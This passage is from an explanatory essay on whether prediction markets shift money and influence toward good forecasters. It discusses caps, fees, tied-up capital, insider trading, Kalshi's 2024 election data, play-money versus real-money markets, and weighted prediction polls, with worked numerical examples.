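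Identifying individual insiders is even harder. *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, a follow-up by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, looks for wallets that bet on few markets and topics and win more than 75% of their long-shot bets. Some traders will fit that description by luck. If 1,000 wallets each made two unrelated bets at $0.35, and that price matched the true odds, about 120 would win both.

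Gómez-Cram and colleagues also flagged suspected insiders in their study of skilled Polymarket traders. *Polymarket's "smart money" is just 3% of users, study finds* reports that these accounts moved prices faster than others but were active around isolated events. Their trades can make the price of one contract more accurate, but they are weak evidence of how well the owners would forecast anything else. Akey and colleagues found that inside information was unlikely to explain the biggest winners' results.

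Traders who change the outcome don't need to forecast it either. French authorities are investigating whether someone used a hair dryer on an airport temperature sensor to win weather bets. *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (Heid, 2026) reports an estimate that manipulation of five-minute Bitcoin contracts moved about $1.28 million from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders over two months.

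### How much weight a rich trader's opinion deserves

In a market of Kelly bettors, a dollar has the same influence on the price whether its owner earned it by forecasting, collecting the spread or trading on a secret. But money earned through technique distorts the forecast only if its owner bets it on an opinion. A market maker who holds equal numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts is not betting on either outcome, however rich they are.

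Makers still slow the sorting, because the spread reduces the profits of good forecasters who trade as takers. Suppose a forecaster has an edge of three cents at the midpoint but pays one cent above the midpoint to trade immediately, which leaves an edge of two cents. With small Kelly bets, a bankroll's growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the edge, so the forecaster's bankroll takes about 2.25 times as long to grow by a given amount.

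A large profit on its own should not change anyone's mind by much. Suppose a contract costs $0.60 and one of Polymarket's most profitable traders puts the probability at 0.80. ForkLog reports that only 12% of such accounts passed the test for skill. If that were the chance that this trader knew the true probability, and otherwise their opinion added nothing to the price, the best estimate would be

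0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.60 = 0.624.

The trader's opinion would be worth about two cents. That figure could be too high, since even skilled forecasters rarely know the exact probability, or too low, since some good forecasters fail the test. A trader who has beaten the midpoint on hundreds of unrelated events in the same field deserves much more weight, even if they have made less money.

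## Deposits, limits and fees that weaken the sorting

On a real exchange, unlike in most theories of market selection, people deposit wages, withdraw profits, pay fees and face limits on what they can bet. As a result, bad forecasters can keep betting for years, while good forecasters' stakes can remain small.

### Losing traders who keep depositing

Suppose a trader has $1,000, loses 10% of it every month and deposits $100 a month from their salary. The deposit replaces the loss, so the bankroll stays at $1,000. If they started with $5,000, they would have about $2,130 after a year and keep drifting toward $1,000. The bankroll settles at the monthly deposit divided by the monthly loss rate, whatever its starting size. Someone who loses only 5% a month can sustain $2,000 with the same deposit.

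The loser's wealth share also depends on what the winners do with their winnings. Suppose the only other trader starts with $1,000 and wins the $100 each month. If the winner leaves these winnings in the market, the loser's share falls from 50% to 31% within a year. If the winner withdraws them every month, each trader still has half the money in the market after ten years, although the loser has paid in $12,000. If both were Kelly bettors, the price would still be halfway between their beliefs.

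Most losing traders on Polymarket could afford to deposit enough to replace their losses. Pew Research Center followed a sample of accounts for six weeks, and more than half of those that lost money lost less than $100.

Some people bet for fun, and others bet out of loyalty. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, registered Republicans on PredictIt in 2016 put 58% of their shares in the presidential market on Donald Trump's side, compared with 36% for registered Democrats. On Kalshi in 2024, people who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the lowest returns of any group. Most of them may never bet again, but the next election will attract others like them. But they had little weight on Kalshi, where traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume.

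### Newcomers who replace those who leave

The presidential winner markets on Polymarket and Kalshi together traded a little under $4 billion during the 2024 campaign. By April 2026, Pew reports, the two exchanges were trading nearly $24 billion a month across all their contracts. Burch (2026), in *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?*, puts their active users in the millions. Volume overstates how much new money came in, since the same dollar can trade many times, but growth this fast is hard to explain without many new traders.

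Skilled traders gain a larger share of the money in a market only if their money grows faster than the total. Suppose they increase their money by 5% a month by winning from others, while new deposits increase the total by 10% a month. If skilled newcomers bring 5% of the new money, skilled traders' share settles at 10%. If they started with half the money, their share would fall to 33% after a year. If deposits added only 4% a month, their share would keep rising until there was little left to win.

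Exchanges also recruit new customers. Hanania, a political commentator who once had high hopes for prediction markets, writes that Polymarket sponsors influencers with large, unsophisticated audiences. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* reports that Kalshi has acknowledged that it has nearly three times as many losing users as winning ones. It cites an estimate that retail bettors on Kalshi lost about $117 million between January and April 2026 on parlays, which pay only if two or more events all happen. Losses of about $29 million a month on one kind of bet can't continue for long unless people keep depositing.

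### Caps on how much a trader can bet

*Limits of Current US Prediction Markets (PredictIt Case Study)* begins with a question often put to people who disagree with a market: if you know better, why aren't you rich? On PredictIt, part of the answer was the $850 cap per contract. A Kelly bettor who thinks an event has a 70% chance and can buy the contract at $0.60 stakes 25% of their bankroll. They reach the cap with a bankroll of $3,400, so growing it to $34,000 wouldn't let them stake any more on that contract.

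When stakes are capped, a few skilled traders therefore can't always offset a large number of loyal bettors by betting more. Suppose 1,000 supporters of a candidate each spend $200 on "yes" at $0.60, to buy about 333,000 contracts in total. The people on the other side must put up $133,000 just to stop the price from rising. That takes 157 traders under an $850 cap, though one rich trader could do it without a cap. PredictIt's *Why is there a $3,500 limit to how much I can buy* puts the cap at $3,500 as of July 2025, which would lower the number to 39.

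*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* attributes the stronger influence of party loyalty on PredictIt to the cap, arguing that it kept profit-seeking traders from growing large enough to set the price. On Kalshi, traders with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume. But the comparison can't isolate the cap's effect, because the two exchanges also differed in their fees and the elections they covered. *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Zitzewitz, 2026) studies how the cap affected prices and treats PredictIt as a case of limits to arbitrage, economists' term for obstacles that keep traders from correcting a wrong price.

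A cap also limits rich traders with bad opinions and lucky winners who have become overconfident. It doesn't necessarily make a market less accurate overall. Research quoted in Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* found that PredictIt was more accurate than Kalshi or Polymarket late in the 2024 campaign.

The type of limit matters too. Schmitz and Rothschild's *Understanding market functionality and trading success* describes the $500 limit at the Iowa markets as a limit on a trader's initial investment. A limit on deposits alone would help the sorting, because winners could still bet their gains but losers couldn't keep adding money.

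### Fees that take the winners' edge

When Schmitz and Rothschild studied PredictIt, it charged 10% of the profit on every winning trade and 5% of any money withdrawn. Suppose a trader buys "yes" at $0.60 when the true probability is 0.70. A win earns $0.36 after the fee instead of $0.40, so the average profit is

0.70 × $0.36 − 0.30 × $0.60 = $0.072.

PredictIt's 10% fee would reduce an expected profit of $0.10 to $0.072. The fee takes 28% of the expected profit, rather than 10%, because PredictIt charges winners but refunds nothing to losers. With the fee, a Kelly bettor's money would take about 1.7 times as long to grow by a given amount. PredictIt also charges 5% on withdrawals, so a trader who turns $1,000 into $1,050 and withdraws it all gets $997.50.

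Fees can also make it unprofitable to correct a visible mistake in prices. *Fee Structure Distortions in Prediction Markets* (Sethi, 2016) found that PredictIt's prices for which party would win the presidency added up to 108%. A trader who bought "no" on all three listed outcomes for $1.96 was guaranteed $2.00, a gain of four cents before fees.

Suppose the three "no" contracts cost $0.40, $0.62 and $0.94. If the favourite wins, the first contract pays nothing and the other two make profits of $0.38 and $0.06. The fee on those profits is 4.4 cents, which turns the certain gain of 4 cents into a small loss. If either other outcome happens, the fee is higher.

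Stershic and Gujral found in *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets* that PredictIt's contracts were chronically mispriced compared with the Iowa markets' contracts. Iowa also had a low limit but charged no trading fees, so PredictIt's limit probably doesn't fully explain the mispricing.

Losing traders also pay fees, sometimes without knowing it, so they lose their money faster. But the fees go to the exchange, so they don't increase the influence of good forecasters.

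### Money tied up until resolution

A change in PredictIt's rules shows how much tied-up money can matter. Until late 2015, PredictIt made traders who bet against several candidates set aside the full cost of every contract, even though only one of those bets could lose. In the market on the 2016 Republican caucuses in Iowa, the combined price of all the candidates' contracts peaked at more than $2, although only one contract could pay out $1.

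PredictIt then began to hold back only the maximum a trader could lose. According to Schmitz and Rothschild, traders used the extra money to push prices down, and the total fell to between $1.10 and $1.20. The new rule let traders bet more on what they already knew, so this did not require them to become better forecasters.

Even after the change, traders who understood the exchange could get better prices. Suppose "yes" costs $0.60 for one candidate and $0.52 for the main rival. Buying "no" on the rival costs about $0.48 and also pays if the first candidate wins. Schmitz and Rothschild studied 6,160 traders in the two parties' Iowa caucus markets. They found that success was more closely linked to spotting the cheapest way to make a bet than to the study's measures of information or funding.

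Waiting for resolution has a cost even under the best rules. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) describes a "no" contract that returns about 4.2% if it pays, but ties up the buyer's money for most of a year. The contract trades at about $0.96, which leaves "yes" at about $0.04 even if everyone is nearly sure the event won't happen. A bank account may pay as much, so few skilled traders will bother to correct the price.

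The paper therefore models the price as the probability multiplied by a discount for waiting. It estimates that this discount accounts for a substantial part of what looks like bad forecasting on distant events. A commenter on Hanania's essay points out that Kalshi, and sometimes Polymarket, pays interest or yield on eligible positions, which reduces the problem.

### Small markets and better-paid work

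A good forecaster may also find too little to buy. In the first section's example, makers offered a thousand "yes" contracts at $0.60 to $0.65 when the true probability was 0.70. If nobody offers more below $0.70, even a trader with a million dollars can expect to earn at most $69, by buying them all.

Many real markets are small. The 24 contracts on House districts that Kalshi opened six days before the 2024 election drew less than $250,000 altogether, or about $10,000 each. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) examined 173 basketball games and found only seven cases during play in which prices within a single market guaranteed a profit. These lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. It found 290 opportunities across related markets, but shallow order books limited how much anyone could make from them.

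Larger pricing errors can last where they are hard to find. Zhai (2026), in *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets*, searched more than 255,000 contracts for prices that contradicted each other. An ideal trader who took every such opportunity on Polymarket would have earned a risk-free 3.5% a week after spreads and fees. Traders have to build software to find these opportunities, which lasted longer where the logical connection between contracts was harder to discover or the trades cost more to carry out.

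Forecasting also pays many people less than a job would. Someone who finds 20 good contracts a year, stakes $850 on each and earns 10% after fees makes $1,700. If the research takes 200 hours, that is $8.50 an hour. Hanania argues that the best forecasters probably run hedge funds, and notes that shares and bank deposits, unlike bets, can grow without anyone else losing.

Another reader of the essay replies that a truly good forecaster could make millions of dollars on prediction markets. That is plausible in busy markets without caps, since hundreds of automated accounts on Polymarket have made more than $100,000 each. It is much less plausible for questions that attract few bettors and take years to resolve.

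### Why bookmakers turn winners away

A bookmaker takes the other side of its customers' bets, so it loses money when they win. AIBM's *Prediction Markets Landscape Scan 2026* (2026) explains that a bookmaker's customers can accept or refuse the odds but, unlike makers on an exchange, can't set them. Many bookmakers limit or ban customers who win consistently, as Chepkova (2026) notes in *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*, but Polymarket does not.

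Suppose two customers each bet $1,000 a month, and one loses 5% on average while the other gains 5%. A bookmaker earns an average of $50 a month from the first and loses $50 a month to the second. If it limits the winner to $5 a bet while the loser still bets $500 at a time, the worse forecaster has a hundred times as much money at stake on each bet. An exchange that charges one cent per contract earns the same from both customers if they trade the same number of contracts.

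A bookmaker that restricts winners can still have accurate odds, because it sets them itself and can learn from the people who beat it. William Hill, for example, changed its weather odds after losing to Piers Corbyn. But whether the odds improve depends on the bookmaker's judgment, and winners don't gain influence over the odds as their money grows.

### Why a market needs people who lose

Even on an exchange that welcomes winning traders, they can profit only if others lose. Chepkova says small traders' orders attract quantitative traders, whose opportunities improve as more ordinary users join. Poor forecasters therefore help to attract the traders who correct their mistakes.

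They can also pay for a market that better-informed traders use. In an earlier example, a maker lost one cent over ten trades, nine with uninformed takers and one with a taker who had seen the news. If the uninformed takers each overpay by another cent, the maker gains eight cents instead and can keep posting offers. Bartlett and O'Hara find a similar pattern on Kalshi, where makers' profits from overpriced "yes" contracts cover what they lose to informed traders.

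In a market with no such people, trade can stop completely. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved this in 1982 with a result now called the no-trade theorem. It applies to rational traders who start with the same beliefs, have no need to insure themselves against the event, and know all this about each other. Such traders won't bet against each other even if they later receive different private information.

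Suppose Dana and Eli both start with an estimate of 0.50. Dana privately sees good news that raises her estimate to 0.60, and Eli privately sees equally strong bad news that lowers his to 0.40. The news cancels out, so anyone who knew both pieces would estimate 0.50.

Dana considers offering $0.55 for a contract, a price that looks cheap to her. Eli would accept only if he had seen bad news, in which case the contract would be worth $0.50 and Dana would have overpaid. Knowing this, she doesn't make the offer. If she offered $0.45 instead, Eli would work out that she must have seen good news, value the contract at $0.50 and refuse to sell. At $0.50, neither expects to gain. No price lets both expect to make money, because one person's profit is the other's loss.

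A White House teleprompter operator made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on what the president would say, according to *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (Platypus Economics, 2026). Anyone who suspects that such a person is on the other side of a trade has good reason to stay out.

Loyal or careless bettors make trade possible again. Suppose half the people offering $0.55 are supporters of a candidate who would buy regardless of the news, and the other half are like Dana. Eli knows the contract is worth $0.40 if the buyer is a supporter and $0.50 if the buyer has seen good news. On average it is worth $0.45, so he can sell at $0.55 and expect to make $0.10. If losses drove out all the supporters, Eli would have no reason to trade or to spend time looking for news.

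### Paying forecasters with a subsidy

Someone who wants a forecast can put up the money that losing traders would otherwise provide. Hanson designed an automated market maker for this purpose. The sponsor chooses an amount *B*, which determines how much money it takes to move the price. If a trader moves the price from *p* to *r* and holds the contracts until resolution, they gain

*B* × (ln *r* − ln *p*)

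if the event happens, and

*B* × [ln(1 − *r*) − ln(1 − *p*)]

if it does not. Either way, the trader receives *B* times the amount by which they reduced the price's log loss, or pays if they increased it. People who make the forecast better earn money even if nobody else in the market is making mistakes.

With *B* set at $1,000 and a starting price of $0.50, the sponsor can lose at most $1,000 × ln 2, or $693, however many people trade. If the true probability is 0.70, a trader who moves the price to $0.70 earns $82 on average. That may be enough for a trader who can answer the question in an hour, but one who needs ten hours of research would earn about $8 an hour. Setting *B* at $10,000 raises the average reward to $823 and the sponsor's largest possible loss to $6,931.

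Hanania suggests heavily subsidising real-money forecasting, and combining it with prestige, for serious questions that attract few gamblers. The subsidy would have to be large enough to compete with forecasters' other work and to make up for the years they might wait to be paid.

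## Whether the sorting makes prices more accurate

Deposits, caps and fees slow the flow of money to good forecasters, yet prediction market prices often forecast well. One possible reason is that good forecasters have gained influence by winning money from worse ones. Another is that good forecasters bet more than other people, using money they earned elsewhere.

Suppose ten Kelly bettors have $1,000 each and the true probability of an event is 0.70. Nine of them believe it is 0.50 and one knows it is 0.70, so the price is $0.52. The informed trader needs half the money in the market to move the price to $0.60. Winning that much from the others typically takes about 27 bets, but the trader could deposit $8,000 from a savings account and move the price there immediately.

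The price alone can't show which of these happened, but the two explanations imply different patterns of accuracy. If accuracy comes from past winnings, prices in a new market should be inaccurate at first and improve as the market ages. If it comes from money that informed people bring with them, prices can be accurate within weeks of opening, but may be inaccurate on questions that attract little money.

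### The marginal trader

Economists have long argued that a few unbiased traders can keep a price accurate even when most traders are biased. Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues called this the marginal-trader hypothesis in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (1992) and tested it on the first Iowa market, which covered the 1988 presidential election. The market's 192 traders invested about $25 on average. Its forecast of George Bush's winning margin was off by less than one percentage point.

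Many of the traders were biased. After the third debate, 80% of Michael Dukakis's supporters thought he had done better than Bush, compared with 22% of Bush's supporters. Each side also tended to buy its own candidate's shares and sell the other's.

An unbiased trader can profit from biased traders on both sides. Suppose a Dukakis share is worth $1.15, but Bush supporters value it at $1.05 and Dukakis supporters at $1.25. An unbiased trader who offers to buy at $1.14 and sell at $1.16 can buy from the Bush supporters and sell to the Dukakis supporters. The price then stays within a cent of the correct value, as long as this trader doesn't run out of money or shares.

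Forsythe and colleagues counted someone as a marginal trader if they posted offers close to the market price, or had posted offers accepted, on at least three days in the last three weeks of the campaign. Only 22 traders qualified. They had invested an average of $56 each, compared with $21 for everyone else, and their median return was 9.6%, compared with zero for the others. Marginal traders who supported Bush and those who supported Dukakis traded Bush shares in much the same way, while the other traders' purchases matched their political preferences.

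These 22 people had about a quarter of the money in the market, but they can't have won it there. The largest profit anyone made was $13.54, on an investment of $250. Their influence came from the money they brought and the way they traded, which fits the second explanation.

The test has some weaknesses. The researchers identified marginal traders by their posted offers, so these traders' higher returns may partly reflect the usual advantage of makers over takers. They also rejected the idea that the market worked because its traders' politics mirrored the electorate's, but biases can cancel without such a match. Bush supporters held 49.7% of the market's value by election day, so if the two camps erred by similar amounts in opposite directions, the average could have been about right without any marginal traders. In a later review, Forsythe, Rietz and Ross (1999) wrote that they had "no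 direct test of this conjecture".

### Who set the price on Kalshi in 2024

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, by Harry Crane and Koleman Strumpf, tests the hypothesis on a much larger market. Kalshi gave them anonymous records of its election trading from October 4, 2024, when it first listed election contracts, to election day, November 5. The table groups traders by how many trades they made. Each group's return is its profit after fees divided by the total value of its trades.

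| Number of trades | Share of traders | Share of volume | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The most active 0.2% of traders accounted for 79% of the volume and were the only group to make money. We would expect this if money had already moved to the best forecasters, but there are other explanations.

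People who lose on their first trade may stop, while those who win have more money to continue, so a trader's results partly determine which group they end up in. Most people who traded only once also backed Kamala Harris, who lost. Crane and Strumpf estimate that about half of the difference in returns between one-time traders and the more active groups comes from which candidate they backed.

Dividing by the value of all trades also pulls active traders' returns toward zero. Someone who buys $100 of contracts, holds them and makes $20 has a return of 20%. Someone who makes the same $20 by buying and selling about $100 of contracts ten times has traded about $2,000, so their return is about 1%.

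The top group didn't pick winners unusually well either. On the two main presidential contracts, these traders paid prices that implied a 51.8% chance of winning, and 50.8% of their purchases won. About 92% of the group's volume came from people who held substantial positions on both sides. Like the marginal traders in Iowa, they mostly traded on price movements instead of backing a candidate.

Frequent traders' politics had little visible effect on their trades. Crane and Strumpf compared traders from strongly Republican postal districts with traders from strongly Democratic ones. Among people who traded only once, those from Republican districts put 31 percentage points more of their money on Republican positions, but among people with more than 100 trades the difference was close to zero. This supports the marginal-trader hypothesis, although the difference was still about 20 points among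 heavy traders who bet mainly on one side.

A month of trading data can show who set the price, but not whether earlier losses had driven anyone out. Most of the contracts resolved only after the election, so before then traders could lose money mainly by selling for less than they had paid. New money also kept arriving, and 63% of the volume came in the last five days. The heavy traders may have made their money by forecasting well elsewhere, but these records don't show whether they did.

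The records also don't show that Kalshi's traders worked out the price themselves. Kalshi's price closely followed prices on Polymarket, at bookmakers and on the British betting exchange Betfair. A trader could profit by keeping Kalshi in line with the others, without having an opinion about the election. On Polymarket, a small group of skilled accounts seems to be responsible for most of the price correction, but it isn't clear that past winnings gave them that influence either.

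Older markets also relied on money that people had made elsewhere. Crane and Strumpf found census records for 80 people whom newspapers had named as bettors on the 1900 election in New York. Bankers and brokers made up 44% of them, compared with 0.6% of the city's men. Between 1884 and 1940, the New York betting markets favored the winner in every presidential election except one.

### How accurate those prices were

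Crane and Strumpf compared daily market prices with three well-known poll-based forecasts. The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better). A dash means the comparison does not include that forecaster for all the contests in the column.

| Forecaster | Presidency | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | – |
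| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

The markets did better than the polling models in the presidential race, but all the scores in that column depend on a single outcome. Kalshi gave Donald Trump an average chance of about 57%, while the models gave 50% or 51%. If Harris had won, the models would have looked better, because a steady forecast of 57% for Trump would have scored about 0.32, against 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Even if 57% was exactly right, a Kelly bettor who believed it would typically need about 234 independent elections, or over 900 years of presidential races, to build a tenfold lead over one who believed 50%.

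The seven battleground states are weaker evidence than seven independent races would be, because Trump won all of them and the polls could have been wrong in the same way in each. The Senate races are a broader test, and the markets were only slightly more accurate than FiveThirtyEight on those.

Kalshi did worse than FiveThirtyEight in the House districts, scoring better in only four of the 24. Someone who had bet on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts against Kalshi's prices would have made 58 cents per dollar before fees. These contracts were only six days old and drew $236,000 in total, while the Senate contracts drew about $10 million. The same exchange did poorly where there was little money to win, as the second explanation predicts, but the sample is too small to rule out bad luck.

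PredictIt had had ten years to sort its traders, but it scored worse on the presidency than Kalshi did in its first month of election trading. Crane and Strumpf blame PredictIt's $850 cap. The gap was much smaller on the two battleground states that PredictIt listed, Georgia and Wisconsin, where PredictIt scored 0.193 and Kalshi scored 0.182.

Another study of the 2024 election, by Clinton and Huang, ranked the exchanges differently. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) says the study covered more than 2,500 political markets and that its results are consistent with the idea that caps protect accuracy by stopping a few large traders from dominating the price. It adds that the exchanges differ in too many ways for the results to prove this. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* quotes a Kalshi spokesperson as saying that the study's method "completely misunderstands prediction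 markets".

*Price as Focal Point* measures accuracy as the share of markets that predicted the outcome better than chance. By that measure, a price of $0.51 on the winner counts as much as one of $0.99, and an exchange can score well by listing easy questions. Crane and Strumpf compare prices for the same contests on the same days, which is fairer but leaves them only a few contests to judge PredictIt by.

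### Play money, where wealth has to be won

In play-money prediction markets, everyone starts with the same amount, so nobody can buy influence with a salary or an inheritance. If the sorting of wealth matters a great deal for accuracy, these markets should have an advantage over real-money ones.

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* by comparing two sites' prices for 208 American football games in late 2003. TradeSports used real money, and an average of $7,530 changed hands on each contract. NewsFutures used play money and let its richest players bid for a few prizes worth a few hundred dollars.

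The researchers detected no difference in accuracy between the two markets. Both sites had an average log loss of 0.631 per game. The average forecast of people in an online contest had a loss of 0.649, and the same statistical test did detect a difference between NewsFutures and this average, so it was sensitive enough to pick up fairly small differences.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggested that two effects might cancel out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information, but wealth can come from luck or inheritance as well as skill. In a play-money market, they argued, people can get rich only by predicting accurately, so wealth is a better guide to whose opinion deserves weight. Some NewsFutures players had built fortunes of up to 20,000 times the starting allowance. The experiment measured only the combined result, so it can't show whether either effect was present.

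Play-money fortunes can also come from luck. NewsFutures gave more play money to players whose balance fell below a certain level, so they could gamble everything and start again for free. A player who stakes everything on fair even-money bets has a one in 16,384 chance of winning 14 in a row, which would multiply their starting balance by 16,384. If each of the site's roughly 11,000 active players tried this twice, one or two would probably succeed.

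Rosenbloom and Notz drew the opposite conclusion about sorting. They argued that losers in real-money markets eventually run out of funds and leave, while play-money markets keep them, according to the summary in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008). Free refills support this argument, but their effect on prices may be small, because a thousand players with one allowance each have only a twentieth as much money as one player with 20,000 allowances. Losers in real-money markets can also refill their accounts, but only with their own money.

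Later comparisons have been more favorable to real money. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical tests of real-money versus play-money prediction markets*, found real-money markets significantly more accurate for events other than sports. One explanation they offered is that anyone can look up bookmakers' odds on a game, so even unmotivated players have a good forecast to copy. Such odds are harder to find for other events, and people with valuable information may prefer a market where they can profit from it.

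This may explain the tie in the football experiment, but the same pattern didn't appear for films. Gruca and colleagues compared forecasts of ticket sales for 19 films from the Iowa markets and the play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange. The play-money forecasts had a slightly smaller average error, but the difference was not statistically significant. In several of the Iowa markets, all the traders were students using money the organizers had given them, so they had less to lose than ordinary bettors.

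Comparing two websites also mixes the effect of money with every other difference between them. Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy (2010), in *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets*, avoided this problem by studying 44,169 trades on iPredict, a site that offered both real-money and play-money contracts. Real-money contracts were significantly more accurate than play-money contracts on the same events. Across all events, including those with only one kind of contract, there was no significant difference. Comparing the same events is the better test because the questions are equally difficult.

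Play-money sites still forecast well. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) found that prices on Manifold, a large play-money site, were about as accurate as those on more traditional platforms. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) reports that the play-money market Hypermind beat Betfair by 17% and PredictIt by 16% on four political events in 2016 and 2017. Servan-Schreiber runs Hypermind, and four events are too few to establish much.

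Hypermind is a purer test of sorting than NewsFutures because it gives no refills. Hypermind (2026) says this weeds out poor performers. Servan-Schreiber's July 2026 accuracy report covers 1,141 markets over 12 years and finds Hypermind about as accurate as Polymarket and Kalshi. That is impressive for a site that pays out only $5,000 a year in prizes. But an overall average can't show whether prices improved as poor forecasters lost their money.

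### Whether prices improve as a market ages

Following one market over several years tests this more directly. Gruca and colleagues did so with the Hollywood Stock Exchange's forecasts of opening-weekend ticket sales for more than 500 films. The average error was 37% in 1999, 30% in 2000, 33% in 2001 and 36% in 2002. The differences between years were not statistically significant.

Gruca and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have offset any benefit from sorting. The exchange had 350,000 registered traders in 1999 and more than a million by May 2003, and it gave each new player two million play dollars. The extra 650,000 players brought in about 1.3 trillion, nearly twice as much as the first 350,000 started with. Experienced players could win this money, but they had to keep winning it from new people. Some years' films may also have been harder to predict than others.

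Markets inside companies provide better evidence that sorting helps. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied markets that Google, Ford and Koch Industries ran for their employees. At first, Google's traders were too optimistic about whether the company would meet its goals, and they overreacted to new information. Ford's traders also overreacted when they forecast weekly car sales. By the end of the period studied, these errors had disappeared from both companies' prices.

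Cowgill and Zitzewitz found evidence that both learning and selection contributed to the improvement. Experienced traders bet against the errors and earned higher returns, which suggests that people learned. Among traders with equal experience, those who had done well before also bet against the errors, and they later earned more and traded more. This suggests selection, because influence shifted toward people who had already shown skill.

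This is the closest match to the sorting mechanism in any of these studies, because past success predicted both later success and later activity while prices improved. But companies have a limited number of employees, and Ford invited only those with relevant expertise. A public exchange that advertises for new customers may never get the same benefit.

Removing losers doesn't always make prices more accurate. In simulations by Kets and colleagues, two inaccurate traders with opposite errors kept the average price close to the truth as long as both survived.

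### Weighting forecasts by past record

Accurate forecasters can also gain influence without betting. In a prediction poll, participants state probabilities and the organizer combines them, giving more weight to people with better records. In the first section's example, one forecaster with a terrible record lowered the plain average of ten forecasts from 0.70 to 0.64. If the organizer gives that person a tenth as much weight as each of the others, the average becomes 0.69.

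Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared prediction markets with polls in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 forecasters to one or the other, which makes it unlikely that one method attracted better people. The forecasters predicted 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The researchers ranked traders in the market by earnings and members of the poll by Brier score.

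The market's prices were more accurate than a plain average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But polls in which people worked in teams beat the market after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the average to correct for too much caution or confidence. For example, squaring the odds turns an overly cautious average of 0.70 into 0.84.

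The experiment shows that past accuracy can be turned into influence without a market, but it's unclear how much the weighting contributed because the winning method also used teamwork, recent forecasts and recalibration. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, teams of up to 15 people worked together and may have learned from one another in ways that the market's traders could not.

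Polls have some practical advantages over markets for sorting forecasters. An organizer can reduce someone's weight after a bad year, even if that person is rich, and can increase a good forecaster's weight without waiting for their winnings to build up. Lucky gamblers gain less because nobody can stake ten times as much on one question as on another. In the experiment, polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

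The organizer still has to choose the weights well, and early records can distort a poll just as they distort a market. This happened in the football contest that Dani and colleagues studied.

More recent comparisons also have too few independent results. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* compares Polymarket with Superforecasters, people chosen for their strong forecasting records, on decisions by four central banks. Its 1,756 daily forecasts cover only 25 meetings, so a few surprising decisions could determine which side looks better.
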